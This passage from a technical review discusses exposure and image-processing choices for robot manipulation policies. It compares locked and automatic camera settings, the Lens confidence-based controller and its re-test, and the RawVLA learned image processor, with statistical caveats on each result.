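A compromise is to lock the exposure for each session instead of permanently. The operator places a grey card on the bench at the start of the day and adjusts the total exposure until the card has the value it had during the demonstrations. If the card read 117 then and reads 97 now, the exposure needs to rise by a factor of

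(117 / 97)^2.2 ≈ 1.5.

The setting then stays constant until the next session. This corrects for slow changes in room light without letting the gripper affect the exposure. It does not correct for a cloud that passes during a rollout, and extra gain adds noise.

This seems to contradict Cowling's advice not to change camera settings after recording the demonstrations. That advice fits a room whose light has not changed, where a new setting can only move the images away from the training data. When the light has changed, the old settings no longer produce the same images, and the policy depends on the images.

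A lux reading measures the light in the room, not the images the policy receives, so Cowling recommends that papers also list the exposure mode, gain, white balance, backlight compensation, autofocus, dynamic frame rate and flicker filter. Cowling also recommends comparing the image statistics of each block of rollouts with those of the training recordings.

Cowling also advises locking exposure at the training value, and reporting that it was locked, when testing how well a policy itself copes with changes in light. With automatic modes on, the test measures the camera and the policy together. That result is more useful for predicting whether the robot will work at dusk, provided the robot will run with the same automatic modes.

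Teams can also make the policy more tolerant of image changes by randomly varying the brightness and colour of its training images or by retraining it with demonstrations from the new conditions.

### The direct comparison in LEGS

The *LEGS* team found no clear difference between fixed and automatic settings (*p* = 0.41). For the policies trained on 200 synthetic demonstrations, the successes divide among the three pretrained models as follows:

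| Pretrained model | Fixed settings | Automatic settings |
|---|---|---|
| ψ0 | 9/20 | 8/20 |
| π0.5 | 3/20 | 1/20 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 11/20 | 9/20 |
| All three | 23/60 | 18/60 |

The gap is 8 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +25. If the fixed settings really were 8 points better, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. Detecting an 8-point difference 80% of the time would take about 500 trials per setting. With 60 trials per setting, the true difference would have to be about 25 points to be detected that often, for example 30% against 55%.

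Success rates were noisy even with the same policies and fixed settings. The first 30 trials, from the paper's main experiment, produced 13 successes, and the next 30 produced 10. That drop of 10 percentage points is larger than the difference between fixed and automatic settings.

The comparison also gave locking an advantage, because the colour correction and the training images matched the fixed settings, yet locking did not produce a clear improvement. A fairer test of which mode to use would record a set of demonstrations in each mode, train a policy on each set, and run it in the same mode, first in steady light and then in changing light.

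The team also notes that locking the camera settings makes the policies sensitive to lighting that differs from that in the original scan of the room.

### Choosing exposure for the model

Auto-exposure aims for a picture that people find well exposed, while locked settings stay the same as conditions change. A third approach is to choose the settings that best suit the vision model. The main evidence for it comes from image classification. In the dark-room experiment that produced the ImageNet-ES benchmark, Baek and colleagues found that a well-chosen ISO, shutter speed and aperture could bring a small classifier close to the accuracy of much larger ones.

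Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, turned this into a controller named Lens. It photographs the scene with several settings, runs the classifier on every photograph and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. If *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *c* for image *x*, the chosen setting is the one that maximises

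max over *c* of *P*(*c* | *x*).

This needs no extra training and no correct labels, only a model that outputs probabilities.

The team tested 12 versions of existing classifiers on two benchmarks. ImageNet-ES shows pictures on a screen. The newer ImageNet-ES Diverse uses printed pictures under six lighting conditions. Both offer 27 manual settings, made from three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The table gives average accuracy:

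| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's auto-exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting, picked afterwards | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and model, picked afterwards | 95.4% | 77.3% |

On the printed pictures, one well-chosen fixed setting did almost as well as Lens and far better than auto-exposure. This result may overstate the case for locking, because auto-exposure did suspiciously badly in these tests. On the screen pictures, it did worse than a setting chosen at random.

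Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested whether Lens would keep its advantage on new photographs. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse and photographed them under five light levels with a different camera and the same 27 manual settings. They did this for all four combinations of print size (small or large) and zoom (out or in). They also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of light, with 288 manual settings. They used the same 12 classifiers.

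| Photographs | Auto-exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.43% | 49.03% | 51.46% | 74.58% |
| Small print, zoomed out | 53.89% | 52.33% | 55.17% | 79.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94% | 59.50% | 60.50% | 81.33% |
| Large print, zoomed out | 86.31% | 85.08% | 86.67% | 94.67% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61% | 87.00% | 87.25% | 95.75% |
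| Scale models | 62.50% | 51.39% | 54.86% | 97.92% |

Lens led auto-exposure by 21 points on the original photographs and trailed it slightly in all four new print setups. The choice of pictures cannot explain the change, because the first row uses the same 20 pictures. How the team made the prints and photographs mattered more than the choice between Lens and auto-exposure. Simply enlarging the print raised auto-exposure's accuracy by about 30 points.

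Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause. The original auto-exposed pictures are darker and blurrier than the new ones, and the team suggests that print quality, lighting, the camera or metering might be responsible. Metering could darken the picture if a white page fills most of the frame. A plain-average auto-exposure loop with a target of 0.16 would darken the page to that level. A mid-grey area of the print, which reflects a fifth as much light as the page, would then come out at 0.032, or an encoded value of 53 instead of 117. The researchers crop away the page, so the classifier would receive only the underexposed picture. However, auto-exposure worked much better in the first new setup, which also had a small print on a white page, so this explanation also requires the two cameras to meter differently.

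The small samples limit what the re-test can show. Each classifier was tested on 100 combinations of picture and light in each print setup, so a gap of 1.6 points amounts to one or two combinations. The scale models had only 12 combinations, so auto-exposure's 11-point lead also amounts to one or two. The results are not good evidence that auto-exposure is better than Lens, but they do show that Lens's large advantage depended on how the original benchmark was made.

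The last column overstates how much better control could still help. At least one setting produced a correct answer for most pictures, which suggests a large opportunity, but counting a picture as correct if any of 27 settings works rewards lucky guesses. If each setting independently had a 5% chance of a lucky correct answer, at least one of the 27 would succeed 75% of the time. Photographs of one scene are far from independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but it probably grows with the number of settings, and the scale models had 288.

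The results on fixed settings may be more useful for a robot. In the four print setups, the best single setting stayed within about 1.3 points of auto-exposure, although the light ranged from 1% to 100% of the lamp's power. The team chose that setting using the test photographs, so its score is an upper limit for a locked camera, and a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse.

Lens would be hard to use on a moving arm. Photographing a scene at all 27 settings takes 2.41 seconds. A version limited to the 18 quickest settings takes 0.16 seconds, but a gripper moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 48 millimetres in that time. That version also lost accuracy on the printed pictures, where one small classifier fell from 39.6% to 31.4%. Many policies output joint movements without a probability for each option, so they have no ready-made confidence score. Baek and colleagues acknowledge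 that confidence can mislead even in classification, because some models are confident when they are wrong.

### A learned image processor

RawVLA, built by Liu and colleagues, replaces the ISP with a neural network that chooses how to convert each RAW image into the colour image the policy receives. RawVLA does not change the exposure time or the sensor's gain. The network has about 887,000 trainable parameters, compared with billions in a typical VLA, and the policy's weights stay frozen.

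The system first merges the last six RAW frames to reduce noise, giving less weight to parts that moved. The network then reads summary statistics of brightness and colour, together with its own previous settings, and outputs an exposure correction *e*, white-balance gains *W*, a colour matrix *A* and a tone curve *T*. If *X* is the merged frame, the policy receives

*T*(2^*e* *AWX*),

with values clipped to the range 0 to 1 before and after the tone curve. The correction *e* can brighten or darken the image by up to six stops. The three white-balance gains always multiply to 1, which stops them from doing the exposure correction's job. Keeping a memory of earlier frames prevents sudden changes in the picture. In one example from the paper, a learned processor without such a memory made the image flicker between frames, and the policy failed the task.

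Training adjusts the image processor to minimise the frozen policy's error in predicting the demonstrated actions, with the gradient passing back through the policy. Two small extra loss terms pull the average brightness towards 0.48 (about 122 on the 0 to 255 scale) and keep the colours within the range of ordinary simulator images.

On RawVLA-Bench, π0.5 had these success rates with the fixed default processing and with RawVLA. RoboTwin 2.0 is a second simulated benchmark, and its tasks use two arms.

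| Light | LIBERO, default | LIBERO, RawVLA | RoboTwin 2.0, default | RoboTwin 2.0, RawVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | 3.60% | 38.72% | 17.32% | 25.98% |
| Low | 59.55% | 89.20% | 51.18% | 63.78% |
| Normal | 96.75% | 96.10% | 70.87% | 67.72% |
| Bright | 75.95% | 81.50% | 56.35% | 65.08% |
| Extremely bright | 21.75% | 66.65% | 38.40% | 63.20% |

The LIBERO results use 2,000 rollouts per cell. For RoboTwin, the paper describes 650 rollouts per cell, but its percentages are consistent with only about 127, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance.

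The team also tested π0.5 on two real arms, running each of four tasks 50 times per condition. In normal light, success was 76.5% with the default processing and 75.0% with RawVLA. In low light, success was 0% with the default processing and 66.5% with RawVLA. The default images in low light were almost black, and the arms did not start moving. The team had trained RawVLA for low light by darkening recorded RAW images by six stops and adding simulated noise, without collecting any demonstrations in the dark.

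None of these comparisons includes auto-exposure. The default processing is fixed, so the results show RawVLA's gain over a locked camera in changing light. Cowling's cameras kept the front image almost unchanged through a 3.4-stop drop in light without any learned component, so ordinary auto-exposure may provide some of that gain.

One of the team's own experiments supports this. The team trained a version of RawVLA for Qwen3-OFT, another VLA in the study, with only the brightness and colour terms, which resemble the targets of auto-exposure and auto white balance. In low light on LIBERO, it reached 72.75%, compared with 81.35% for the full system. A version trained only on the action error scored 0%. The action error contributed more on RoboTwin, where the policy was π0.5. The version without it averaged 47.9% over the five light levels, compared with 57.1% for the full system. These extra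 experiments need some caution because two of the paper's tables give different figures for the same Qwen3-OFT system in bright light, 82.5% and 43.4%, although their figures for low and normal light agree exactly.

A learned processor can also lower a policy's success. DarkISP, an earlier one designed for recognising objects in the dark, reduced success on the real arms in normal light from 76.5% to 50.0%. RawVLA requires a camera that delivers RAW images, which many webcams do not, and a separately trained processor for each policy. It cannot recover highlights that clipped at the sensor, so someone still has to choose a suitable exposure time and gain.

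It also did not help every kind of policy. The comparison included two world-action models, which predict future video as well as actions and tolerate a narrower range of images. In low light, each succeeded in fewer than 1% of rollouts with every image processor tested.
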